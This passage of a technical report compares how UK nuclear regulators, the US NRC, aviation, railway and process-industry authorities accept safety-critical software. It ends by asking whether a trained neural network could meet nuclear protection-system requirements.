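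Other regulators had similar concerns. According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*, the Finnish regulator first raised questions in December 2008 and the French regulator followed in October 2009. The three regulators announced their position jointly at the start of November. Process Engineering's *Nuclear reactors spark concerns over lack of safety/control separation* (2009) reported that all three had raised the matter with AREVA. Their agreement made the objection harder to dismiss as peculiarly British, although each regulator still had to agree its own solution.

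### A third system, without computers

EDF and AREVA agreed to add a Non-Computerised Safety System, which would act if both computer platforms failed. It has four divisions with two-out-of-four voting, and operators can work the equipment through manual controls wired directly to the switchgear. The companies also promised to provide class 1 displays and controls, to make network communication one-way out of the protection system, and to justify any exceptions individually. In HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, the inspector called the response encouraging and let the design proceed to Step 4.

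The companies changed their reliability claims as follows:

| System | Original pfd | Revised pfd |
|---|---|---|
| TELEPERM XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | None provided | 1 in 1,000 |
| All of them, if they fail independently | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The combined figure is the same, but the revised case depends much less on any one computer system. Without the third system, the lower claims would have combined to only 1 in a million.

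Multiplying the systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently, and they shared some equipment. One set of modules prepared sensor signals for all three, and some of those modules contained computers. Another set selected which system's command reached each pump or valve. If a fault in the shared modules blocked 1 demand in 100,000, for example, the three systems together would fail at least that often.

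The companies' risk model also left out common cause failure of identical components in different systems. The reason given in the risk analysis chapter of EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report, is that such components have different functions and are tested and maintained differently. Those differences may justify the omission for wear in circuit breakers, but they do little to protect against a design mistake present in every copy.

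In ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), the inspector therefore required the companies to justify the reliability of any component used by more than one line of protection, and the pfds of the three systems, separately and in combination. ONR had closed the original regulatory issue in November 2010, but the details of the non-computerised system did not arrive in time for the Step 4 assessment. SPPA-T2000 was another problem because parts of it were thought to be obsolete and the companies would need a different version for Britain.

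The companies then proposed a newer version of SPPA-T2000 and different types of module for both shared jobs. In ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the inspector judged their submissions good enough to close all the issues in this area. The detailed design of the British version did not yet exist, so the licensee would have to supply much of the evidence.

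### Checking the TELEPERM XS software

A tool generates most of the EPR's protection software from diagrams. The software chapter of EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012) explains that engineers draw these diagrams by connecting ready-made function blocks, each tested in advance. A block might, for example, compare a reading with a limit. This method avoids many ordinary coding mistakes, but an engineer can still connect the wrong blocks, and a fault in the code generator could affect all four divisions.

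TELEPERM XS had some clear strengths. Its developers had followed nuclear standards from the start, in the early 1990s, whereas many competing platforms began as general industrial products that someone later qualified for nuclear use. ONR also found that its timing was predictable and that it checked itself for errors. But the inspector found several gaps in the evidence for production excellence:

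- The assessment did not find a document specifying what the platform was required to do.
- The inspector could not clearly follow requirements from the specifications through the design to the tests.
- The independent assessors reviewed some of the development team's checks instead of doing their own.
- Engineers planned to test the plant's program in a simulator using one version of the compiler, then use another version for the real system.

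EDF and AREVA were at first unfamiliar with independent confidence building measures. The programme they eventually proposed consisted mainly of statistical testing, static analysis and a check on the compiler.

For a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, ONR expected 50,000 statistical tests, but the companies committed to 5,000. If all 5,000 succeeded, they would support a pfd of only about 1 in 1,100 at 99% confidence, or give 39% confidence in the claimed 1 in 10,000. The inspector called statistical testing "the only way that probabilistic claims can be validated for complex systems". That position is stronger than ONR's general guidance, which does not require such tests.

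The disagreement was partly about time. If each test took ten minutes, one rig would need about five weeks for 5,000 tests and almost a year for 50,000. In their *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011), EDF and AREVA committed to working out how many tests were reasonably practicable, given the cost, the delay and the other uses of the equipment. They also proposed a research project on running 50,000 tests on a simulator, but ONR still expected 50,000 on representative hardware.

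The proposed tests had other limits. Engineers would test one real division and simulate the other three, so they would need separate evidence that the real divisions communicate and vote correctly. They might also have to shorten some of the system's time delays to finish the tests in a reasonable time, as engineers did at Sizewell B. Each change makes the tested system a little less like the one in the plant. For later versions of the software, EDF and AREVA planned to argue for fewer tests.

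The other two checks drew on methods from Sizewell B. For static analysis, the companies planned to use MALPAS, which assessors had used there. An initial study suggested that it would work on TELEPERM XS code, but the companies had yet to show that it could handle the whole program. To check the compiler, they preferred to compare the machine code with the source code, as Sizewell B's engineers had done for all the primary system's software except some less critical self-testing modules. The tools would need adapting, and if this failed, the companies would instead use a standard set of compiler tests and stress testing.

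The licensee at Hinkley Point C, which is building two EPRs, took over responsibility for these checks. One of ONR's Assessment Findings requires the licensee to carry out the statistical tests before the reactor raises power. Others require it to fill the gaps in the development records before safety equipment reaches the site. Hinkley Point C is still under construction, so the EPR's acceptance in December 2012 is evidence that ONR found the plan adequate, not that the finished software passed.

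In their risk analysis, Hinkley Point C's analysts still divide each digital system into parts, as the EPR's safety report did. This lets them see whether a fault would disable one function or everything on the platform. The ATLAS Consortium described this method in 2022.

### Designs that began with a non-computer system

Later designers included a non-computer system from an earlier stage. This table compares their arrangements with the EPR's:

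| Design | Computer-based protection | Non-computer protection | Main work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR, as accepted | TELEPERM XS, 1 in 10,000; SPPA-T2000, 1 in 100 | Third system, 1 in 1,000 | Detailed design, development records and statistical tests |
| UK HPR1000 | FirmSys, 1 in 10,000 | Secondary protection system | Compensating work on FirmSys and clearer requirements |
| Rolls-Royce SMR, after Step 2 | Platform not chosen, 1 in 1,000 | Main class 1 system, 1 in 10,000 | Choice of suppliers, and evidence for both systems |

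The UK HPR1000 is a Chinese pressurised water reactor that China General Nuclear, EDF and a partner company proposed for Britain. Its main protection system runs on the Chinese FirmSys platform, and its secondary protection system uses hardware. In ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), the inspector judged that the hardware platform was different enough from the other platforms.

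The software was the weaker part of the case. The designers had found "significant shortfalls" when they compared how FirmSys was produced with what ONR expects for class 1. They proposed a programme of compensating work, which ONR considered suitable. The inspector also found that requirements were unclear and hard to trace across all the computer platforms and systems.

The argument for the protection system's probability of failure on demand was weak at one stage. A June 2020 version that ONR reviewed supported the figure of 1 in 10,000 partly by stating that production and independent checks would be rigorous enough for the highest class. That statement can justify the figure only once someone has defined the checks and carried them out. ONR eventually recommended accepting the design's control and instrumentation, with 24 Assessment Findings for a future licensee.

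Rolls-Royce SMR has gone further in reducing reliance on software in its design for a largely factory-built 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor. The class 1 protection system is hardwired, and the computer-based system is only class 2. According to ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024), both systems cover the category A protection functions. At Sizewell B, by contrast, the non-computer system covers only the more frequent faults.

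The computer system will sometimes act first, even though it is in the lower class, because it can shut the reactor down in a more elaborate way that makes restarting easier. The hardwired system can remain simple because it only has to make the plant safe. Together the two would achieve a pfd of 1 in 10 million if they failed independently.

This arrangement also makes the software easier to justify, because it needs a pfd of only 1 in 1,000. That is still stricter than the 1 in 100 that ONR initially accepts for class 2, so Rolls-Royce SMR will need a stronger case than usual. ONR also praised the hardwired system as a defence against cyber attack, since an attacker cannot reprogram it.

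The inspector found no fundamental shortfall that could prevent construction, but the design was at an early stage. Rolls-Royce SMR had not chosen a supplier for any of the platforms. It had not yet found independent measurements to trigger the two systems for every fault. The hardwired platform would also host a system for monitoring severe accidents, so a common fault could disable both.

A trial assessment of cyber risks contained more basic mistakes. It described the class 1 hardwired system as a secondary layer of protection, and assumed without good reason that an attack could affect only one division of the computer system. Rolls-Royce SMR agreed to redo the work in Step 3, the detailed assessment. ONR also decided to wait until that step to judge the suppliers' evidence, the independent checks and whether the two protection systems are independent.

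### Which objections keep coming back?

Designers now anticipate the main objections to the EPR's architecture. The UK HPR1000 and the Rolls-Royce SMR both have a non-computer protection system, and their designers don't claim a pfd better than 1 in 10,000 for a computer. In the Rolls-Royce SMR, signals also pass only from higher-class systems to lower-class ones. Designers can settle these matters on paper, and ONR can check them, before anyone has written the final software.

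Problems with the evidence have been more persistent. When Westinghouse paused the assessment of its AP1000 reactor in 2011, 51 issues remained unresolved across all subjects. ONR records that one was the poor quality of the safety justification for the protection system. The EPR and the UK HPR1000 both had requirements that inspectors could not trace properly. Rolls-Royce SMR keeps its requirements in a database with tools for tracing them, but it planned to give ONR only text copies. The inspector could not yet see how a reader would get from each claim to its supporting evidence.

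Designers also still have trouble with the two-part argument for software. Rolls-Royce SMR's first plans listed the assessment of production excellence as an independent check, which would have blurred the distinction between the two parts. The company agreed to correct this, but did not plan the additional, fully independent review of how the software was produced that ONR's principles call for. The inspector left open whether other evidence, such as extensive records of reliable operation, might help compensate for the missing review.

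Progress on smart devices has been slower but clearer. EDF and AREVA did not submit a suitable method for justifying them during the EPR's Step 4 assessment, and ONR made this a GDA Issue. For the UK ABWR, a Hitachi-GE boiling water reactor that ONR assessed from 2014, consultants tried out a class 1 assessment on a real temperature transmitter. The UK HPR1000's designers then showed that their own method was practicable. Rolls-Royce SMR wants to use the international nuclear standard IEC 62671 instead of the British EMPHASIS questionnaire. This could make one assessment useful in more countries, but ONR found the standard much less rigorous about software development, so the company must add its own requirements.

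The next design will test how far foreign evidence can help. *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (World Nuclear News, September 2026) reported that the government had directed the regulators to assess the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy. The assessment was to begin once the regulators had arranged the timetable and staff. X-energy and its British partner, Centrica, want to build the first Xe-100s at Hartlepool.

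X-energy hopes to reuse documents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has already reviewed. This could save work, but the EPR review suggests the savings may be limited. In that review, ONR took into account the Commission's completed safety assessment of TELEPERM XS but still asked for statistical tests, static analysis and a check on the compiler.

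## How do other countries and industries accept safety software?

Anyone who approves safety software has to decide how often the system may fail, whether to give the software its own failure figure, what evidence to ask for, who should check it, and how to deal with a single mistake that defeats several channels at once. ONR starts from the plant's risk, normally accepts a claim of no better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a computer system, and wants a dissimilar backup for the most demanding jobs. Many other regulators and industries refuse to give software a failure figure.

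### The document ONR shares with other regulators

ONR's closest foreign counterparts are the other members of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software. Two European Commission working groups created the Task Force in 1994, and it published its common position in 2000. After the Commission disbanded one of the groups in 2005, the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association invited the Task Force to carry on. Organisations from Canada, South Korea and China have since joined those from Belgium, Finland, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. No French organisation is a member, although France has the most reactors in Europe.

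British inspectors have played a large part in the work. Wainwright, who helped set out the approach to Sizewell B's software, belonged to the Task Force until 1999, and a British inspector has chaired it since 2007.

National rules still apply alongside the common position, which is not a standard or a set of regulations. Some of its recommendations began as proposed requirements that failed to win unanimous support. For the 2026 revision, members updated seven chapters, including those on tools, formal methods, independent assessment and operating experience.

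The members' main tool is the plan for evidence, which the licensee and regulator agree at the start of a project. The Task Force calls it the safety demonstration plan. It covers all the software in systems important to safety, including programs inside bought-in devices, and states who will do the work and how independent they will be. Members ask for evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. In Britain, staff competence is part of production excellence.

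Agreeing on an early plan for what the licensee has to show can save work as well as add it. The parties may find that some routine document supports no claim and drop it, or notice a missing claim while the design is still easy to change. Suppose the plan includes a claim that the system will respond within 200 milliseconds, but it later takes 240 in tests. The parties can check whether the plant could tolerate 240, change the design, add a compensating claim or plan further work. The licensee must also report evidence against its claims, such as failed tests.

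The Task Force is wary of relying on compliance with rules or standards, because compliance "often fails to demonstrate convincingly by itself" that a system is safe enough. It also warns that a licensee can collect many kinds of evidence without connecting them to a claim. Setting safety goals avoids both problems only if the goals are complete.

In some countries, assessors approve a platform's hardware and basic software once, without reference to a particular plant, and then examine what is specific to each plant. This avoids repeated work, but the general approval covers only the components, and a program that is correct with one plant's data can be wrong with another's.

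### The United States: suppose the software has failed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken part in the Task Force's meetings since 2009 without becoming a member. It publishes the common position as a technical reference but does not endorse it for regulatory use. The NRC added two appendices to the 2022 revision to help its staff use the document when they revise American guidance.

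American rules are more prescriptive than British ones because federal regulations require designers to follow particular standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). According to NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), anyone who has applied to build a reactor since May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, the standard for safety systems. In December 2025, NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which would add an explicit requirement to address common cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. NRC would treat the standard's advice on how to do so as guidance.

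NRC has numerical benchmarks for the whole plant, such as core damage less than once in 10,000 years, but sets no pfd for the protection system's software. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for its reviewers, explains that this is because traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a common cause failure in digital equipment is. NRC thinks the consequences of such a failure are easier to analyse.

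The applicant therefore takes each accident in the plant's safety report and assumes that a shared mistake has disabled the digital system. In a loss of feedwater, for example, all four channels might do nothing. Engineers then calculate what happens to the reactor, normally from realistic starting conditions instead of the worst ones. Another automatic system might shut the reactor down, or the operators might have time to do it by hand. The applicant must also consider the opposite failure, in which the software starts equipment unnecessarily and causes an incident.

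This method doesn't require an estimate of how often the software fails, but it can lead to the same expensive backup for a remote possibility as for a serious one. Under the policy the NRC adopted in 1993, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of protection if a shared failure could disable a safety function.

The NRC's staff asked the five-member Commission to relax this policy in August 2022. The Commissioners agreed, with amendments, in May 2023, and the staff issued the new review guide a year later. An applicant may now argue that a common cause failure is not risk significant, or that measures other than diversity prevent it or limit its effects. Diversity is still required if the failure is risk significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate.

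The diverse means can be a system of lower safety grade, if it is good enough for the job, or a manual control, if operators have enough time. NRC also asks for separate displays and controls in the main control room, though these "do not have to be safety grade or hardwired". An applicant may propose a different approach that is equally safe. NRC's approach has no direct equivalent to ONR's preference for a backup without computers.

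The new policy brings back the software failure probability that the old one avoided. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 years, and the existing backup fails on 1 demand in 100. If the digital system always fails too, this fault causes core damage once in 100,000 years. NRC's general guidance on risk treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as very small. To stay below that, the applicant must argue that the software works on at least nine demands in ten. This claim about the software's reliability is weak and probably true, but ONR would still require a software case to support it.

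### Who approves an American upgrade?

American operators have been replacing old equipment in their plants, which has raised the question of how much NRC needs to see before it approves a change. In August 2021, NRC approved an upgrade to the computers at Waterford 3, in Louisiana, that calculate how close the fuel is to its limits. It used its "alternate review process", which allows it to approve a change before the supplier has finished testing the system, based on the design and the licensee's plan for supervising the supplier. ONR's independent checks, by contrast, normally take place on the finished product.

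Under regulation 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee may alter its plant without prior approval if its own evaluation shows that the change meets certain criteria, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. NRC inspectors found inconsistencies in how licensees had carried out and recorded these evaluations for digital equipment. In 2018 NRC therefore issued guidance on "qualitative assessments", in which engineers argue, without calculating a probability, that a failure is unlikely.

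Many licensees thought that this guidance ruled out replacing a reactor protection system without approval. NRC calls this "a mistaken impression" and published a draft in November 2026 that removes the wording behind it, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). NRC has not made a final decision, and a licensee would still have to meet the regulation's criteria.

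A wider proposal would make those criteria easier to meet. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that, under rules proposed in July 2026, licensees could use the plant's probabilistic safety analysis to support these evaluations. NRC hopes to have a final version ready for the Commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027. If both changes go ahead, an American operator could replace protection software based on its own evaluation, and NRC might examine the argument only in a later inspection. This would speed up upgrades, but the 2018 guidance exists because inspectors had found those evaluations inconsistent.

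### Civil aviation: 71 objectives and no failure rate

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours also comes from a division. Regulators noted that serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and that failures in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, which left one in a billion hours for each. Separately, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

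An aircraft manufacturer first considers what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The severity of the result determines the software's level, from A to E. The developer then follows DO-178C, the standard that most aviation authorities accept for airborne software. The standard sets objectives, such as showing that every requirement has a test. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

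| Worst effect of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |

Level E software, whose failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives.

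The tests become more thorough at higher levels. At level C, they must run every statement in the program, and at level B, every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests may be enough to meet this objective. This approach catches mistakes such as writing "or" for "and" while keeping the number of tests practical.

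The rates in the table apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, and no part of them is allocated to software. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate and that safety analysts must not use it as one. To calculate the chance of losing a flight control, analysts use failure rates for sensors, processors and wiring. For the software, they check that the developer has met the objectives for its level, and they effectively treat its failure rate as zero in the calculation.

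To guard against common-cause failures, engineers look for anything that supposedly independent items share, such as a power supply, a location in the aircraft or a specification. If two items are sufficiently independent and only their joint failure would be catastrophic, the manufacturer may develop both to level B instead of one to level A. Diverse software is one way to support the claim of independence, but regulators do not always demand it.

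### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every objective on every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to make many findings on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how this can go wrong. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS read only one at a time. In each accident, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

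The code did what its requirements called for. The mistakes came earlier, when Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" instead of catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. This classification allowed Boeing to justify relying on a single sensor. Investigators for the House of Representatives transportation committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

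Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had left much of the work to Boeing's staff, and information about the change was scattered across documents that few people read as a set.

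An independent review of the assumption about pilots might have helped, but more tests of the code would not, because testers would have checked it against the same requirements. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to validate such assumptions itself before letting a manufacturer approve a critical design feature. A British nuclear licensee faces a similar conflict of interest because it pays for its own independent checks. A wrong safety class would weaken every later stage of its safety case, just as the assumption about pilots weakened the tests of the code.

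### Railways: when in doubt, stop the train

Railway engineers have an advantage over aircraft designers because a stopped train is usually safe. They can therefore connect two or three signalling computers to check one another, and stop the trains if the computers' outputs differ. This protects well against hardware failures, but not against a fault in a program that all the computers run. They will all produce the same wrong output, as they would in a reactor.

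European rules set a design target of one dangerous failure per billion operating hours for a function whose failure could directly kill several people. Engineers convert such targets into safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 covers rates between one failure per 100 million hours and one per billion. They compare the calculated hardware failure rate with the target, but they assign the software only a SIL, not a failure rate.

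EN 50716, the European railway software standard published in 2023, replaced separate standards for signalling and for software on trains. For each safety integrity level, it lists techniques for specification, design, coding and testing, with more of them highly recommended or mandatory at higher levels. It also separates the people who write the software from those who verify and validate it. An independent assessor then reviews the project's evidence, and may ask for more, to judge whether the process and the product are good enough. The assessor does not usually repeat the technical analysis with different tools, which ONR does expect of the independent team for a class 1 system.

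An incident in Wales in October 2017 tested both the comparison of computers and the independent assessment. The signalling system on the Cambrian Coast line sends speed limits to trains by radio. After an automatic restart one evening, it stopped sending the temporary limits, but the signallers' screen still showed them as loaded. Four trains ran without them the next morning. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people time to get clear.

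One software failure could affect both the data sent to the trains and the signallers' screen. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the designer had counted on signallers to check that screen as a separate safeguard. The project had an independent safety assessor, but the safety justification was incomplete, so the assessor had no complete argument to examine. Nobody noticed the weakness during design, approval or testing. Nobody was hurt, and the investigators learnt of the fault only because a driver reported that the restrictions were missing.

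### Refineries and chemical plants

The process industries use the method most similar to ONR's calculation. Their standard, IEC 61511, adapts the general standard IEC 61508 for plants that handle oil, gas and chemicals. Engineers estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply that frequency by the failure probability of each layer of protection, and compare the result with what the company can tolerate.

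For example, suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every five years. An ordinary control system fails to correct it one time in 10, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The vessel would then burst about once every 5,000 years. If the company tolerates a burst no more than once every 100,000 years, it needs a further safety system with a pfd of 1 in 20 or better, which falls within SIL 1. Engineers may not normally claim a pfd better than 1 in 10 for an ordinary control system in this calculation, a limit similar to the one ONR sets for software without a full case.

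They also quantify common cause failure, but mainly for hardware. For example, a valve that develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours and is tested once a year has an average pfd of about 1 in 230. Two such valves, either of which could do the job, would have a pfd of about 1 in 39,000 if they failed independently. If 5% of faults disable both valves, the pfd is about 1 in 4,100, and these shared faults cause roughly 90% of the failures.

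The pfd in the safety calculation normally comes from hardware data, although it may look like a figure for the whole system. For software, the developer instead shows that it used the techniques IEC 61508 recommends for the required SIL. Buyers often rely on certificates from private bodies such as Germany's TÜV organisations. Someone outside the project team also assesses the complete system, and this assessor must be more independent at higher SILs.

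In 2017 attackers broke into the Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were certified for use up to SIL 3 and had three processors that voted on every decision. Staff had left a key switch in the position that allows reprogramming, so the attackers could load their own code. A check between the processors eventually found a mismatch, and the plant shut down safely. The certificate covered the controller as a product and could not guarantee that staff would set the switch correctly. The three identical processors also gave little protection against someone who could reprogram them all.

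### One in a billion of what?

ONR counts failures per demand and aviation regulators count them per hour, so ONR's 1 in 10,000 can't be compared directly with aviation's one in a billion, even though aviation's number is 100,000 times smaller. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for each measure. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 is the best in the SIL 2 band on the scale for systems that act on demand. If such a system faces one demand every ten years, its hourly rate of dangerous failures almost reaches SIL 4 on the scale for systems in continuous use.

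The total number of operating hours also matters. If one type of airliner flies 10 million hours a year, a failure condition that occurs once in a billion hours will happen in the fleet about once a century. A hundred such conditions would cause about one accident a year. Sizewell B's designers aimed to keep uncontrolled releases below one in a million years at a single station. An airliner carries a few hundred people, while a large release could affect a whole region, so society has reasons to want different frequencies for the two.

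The figures also cover different equipment. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to everything that could contribute to an aircraft failure condition, including sensors and wiring. ONR's 1 in 10,000 figure applies to one computer system, including its software. American benchmarks for core damage cover the whole plant.

Finally, some reliability figures come from measurement and others from trust in a development process. Engineers can support a failure rate for a relay with records of thousands of relays. Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, so the software's contribution to aviation's target rests on the development process. Most of the support for ONR's figure also comes from the development process, unless the licensee tests the system statistically.

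### Is it better to leave the number out?

The best argument against giving software a numerical probability of failure in a safety case, such as 1 in 10,000, is that engineers will multiply it by other figures and get a result that looks more certain than it is. They can't do this with a rating such as "level A". The American method of assuming that the software has failed is safer still, because it protects the plant even if everyone has badly overestimated the software.

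Aviation's record gives this view some support. Airliners have flown hundreds of millions of hours with software developed to DO-178C or its predecessors, and investigators have rarely if ever traced a fatal crash to code that departed from its requirements. But even 300 million hours without such a crash would show only that the rate is below about one per 100 million hours, at 95% confidence, and those hours cover many different programs. The record also leaves out errors in the requirements themselves, such as those in MCAS.

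One argument for ONR's practice of putting a number on software reliability is that a risk calculation without one still makes an assumption about the software. If the calculation includes every component except the software, the analyst has treated the software as perfect. American applicants who argue that a software failure is not risk significant may also need a probability for it. ONR's practice at least makes the assumption explicit, so an inspector can object to it and a tester can try to disprove it.

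The figure also shows when a plant relies too heavily on its computers, as the original EPR design did. An American reviewer might have demanded a backup for other reasons, but with a figure, the regulator can also work out how reliable the backup has to be.

ONR's figure is more useful as a limit on the reliability designers may expect from any program than as an estimate of a particular program's reliability. Used as a limit, it is compatible with the American practice of asking what happens if the software fails anyway. British designers need to stay within the limit and also answer that question. The table compares the six approaches on the five points.

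| Approach | Numerical target | Does software get a figure? | Main evidence | Who checks | Common cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear | A pfd for each protection system, from the plant's risk | Yes, normally 1 in 10,000 at best | Production excellence and examination of the finished system | Assessors independent of the supplier; ONR samples the case | Diverse protection for stricter targets, normally with one system free of computers |
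| Regulators' common position | Optional, with extreme caution below 1 in 10,000 | Only if the system has a numerical target | Product, process and staff competence, under a plan agreed at the start | Independent assessors and the national regulator | Diversity as needed; members recommend considering a simple non-computer system |
| US nuclear | Benchmarks for the whole plant, such as core damage per year | Not normally, though a risk-based argument may need one | Compliance with IEEE 603, and analysis of diversity and defence in depth | NRC, or the licensee alone for some changes | Suppose it happens, then show that the plant copes; or show that it is preventable or not risk significant |
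| Civil aviation | 1 in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition | No | Up to 71 objectives under DO-178C | The aviation authority, which delegates many findings to manufacturers' staff | Search for shared causes; independent items, sometimes with diverse software |
| Railways | 1 dangerous failure in a billion hours for the most critical functions | No | Techniques in EN 50716 for the required SIL, and a safety case | An independent safety assessor | Computers check each other and stop the trains if they disagree; good development practice for shared software faults |
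| Process industries | A pfd or hourly rate for each safety function | No separate figure | Hardware calculations, and IEC 61508 techniques for the required SIL | An assessor outside the project team, often with a private certificate for the product | A percentage allowance for hardware; separate layers of protection |

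## Could a system built by machine learning pass?

The approaches in that comparison all assume that somebody has decided, step by step, what the software should do. In machine learning, engineers choose a general form of program, such as a neural network, and a computer adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a set of examples. For a protection system, the examples might be simulated accidents, each labelled to show whether the reactor should trip.

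In the 2026 edition of the common position, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software states that its requirements and recommendations "remain applicable" to artificial intelligence (AI), including machine learning, so a learned protection system gets no easier treatment. Its definition of software includes the data that determine a system's calculations, which would cover a learned system's weights. The Task Force accepts that alternatives to its requirements may sometimes be good enough, but thinks they could be hard to justify. It does not claim that a learned system could comply, and it did not consider whether digital technology is appropriate at all.

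### Six requirements

The verdicts in this table are for a small neural network that reads plant sensors, decides whether to trip the reactor, and does not change after training.

| Requirement | Could the network meet it? |
|---|---|
| A complete specification | In altered form: a required result and an acceptable error rate |
| Code traceable to the specification | No |
| Static analysis | In altered form: full analysis of the surrounding code, but proof of only a few properties of the network |
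| Avoidance of complexity | No, although the code may look simple |
| Control of changes | Yes, but every change means testing everything again |
| Statistical testing | Yes, if engineers can justify the operational profile and the oracle |

The first problem is the specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, explains that the training data effectively become the specification, and may not match what the designers intended. If engineers could state the right answer for every input, as they can for a trip on low pressure, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. A network is more attractive for a harder job, such as judging from many readings how close the fuel is to overheating. For that job, engineers can specify the result they want, undamaged fuel, but perhaps not the best response to every pattern of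 readings.

An assessor can find the line in an ordinary program that compares the pressure with its limit, but a neural network has no such line because its behaviour comes from all its weights together. This weakens the case for production excellence, even if the makers follow a good standard. In conventional development, each stage should expose mistakes made in earlier ones, but Adelard thinks this is unlikely to work when nobody can trace intentions through to behaviour.

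A neural network can satisfy many of ONR's coding rules and still be hard to understand. It can run the same steps on every cycle, with fixed loops and no recursion, and a single test may run nearly every line of its code. But a network with 20 inputs, two layers of 50 units each and one output has 3,651 learned numbers, and no engineer can say what each one is for.

Static analysis can show that the code around these numbers never divides by zero. According to Adelard, independent checks on the trained model itself are often limited to testing it from the outside, but more is possible for very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 units each, which other researchers had developed to help aircraft avoid collisions. A similar proof might show that a network always trips the reactor below a certain pressure, though it would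 cover only the properties that engineers had thought to state.

Engineers can easily keep a trained network fixed and record exactly which data and settings produced it. Correcting it is harder, because retraining a network to fix one error can change its response to any input, so the corrected version needs the full set of tests again. Adelard considers a network that keeps learning in service infeasible to justify in most cases.

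Adelard also doubts that testing can cover enough of a network's possible inputs, because the network's answers may change abruptly between two similar cases. This is a strong objection to testing a few chosen cases and assuming that the cases in between will work, but statistical testing does not depend on that assumption. The figure of 46,050 failure-free tests for a pfd of 1 in 10,000 applies to a network as much as to any other program, if the usual conditions hold.

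Those conditions are harder to meet for a network. It usually performs best on cases that were common in its training data, and real accidents are rare, so engineers would have to train it mostly on simulations. If they also tested it on the same simulator, an error in the simulated physics would affect both the training and the tests. The network could then pass every test and still respond wrongly to a real leak. Ageing sensors could also gradually shift the readings away from anything in the training data.

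The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators are more pessimistic. They state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) that nobody yet has a way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. That seems too strong for a small, fixed network with a credible operational profile, since tests could support a figure. But ONR requires both parts of the software case to be sound. A network that passed all 46,050 tests would still have a weak case for production excellence, so a licensee probably could not claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for it.

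### What has ONR said and done?

ONR has been studying the question since at least 2021, when Adelard advised it that the SAPs were "themselves strong" but that the guidance beneath them would need to be interpreted for AI. In a 2024 policy statement, ONR reported that this research had found its approach fundamentally sound, and ONR commissioned a second phase. ONR also chairs work on an International Atomic Energy Agency document about the safety and security of AI in the nuclear industry.

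ONR and the Environment Agency have also run two "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators and companies discuss a possible use of AI without a formal application. The first, a 2023 pilot, considered a robotically operated glovebox and the use of AI in arguments about structural integrity, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). The second ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR (2026) reports that more than 20 people from ten organisations took part.

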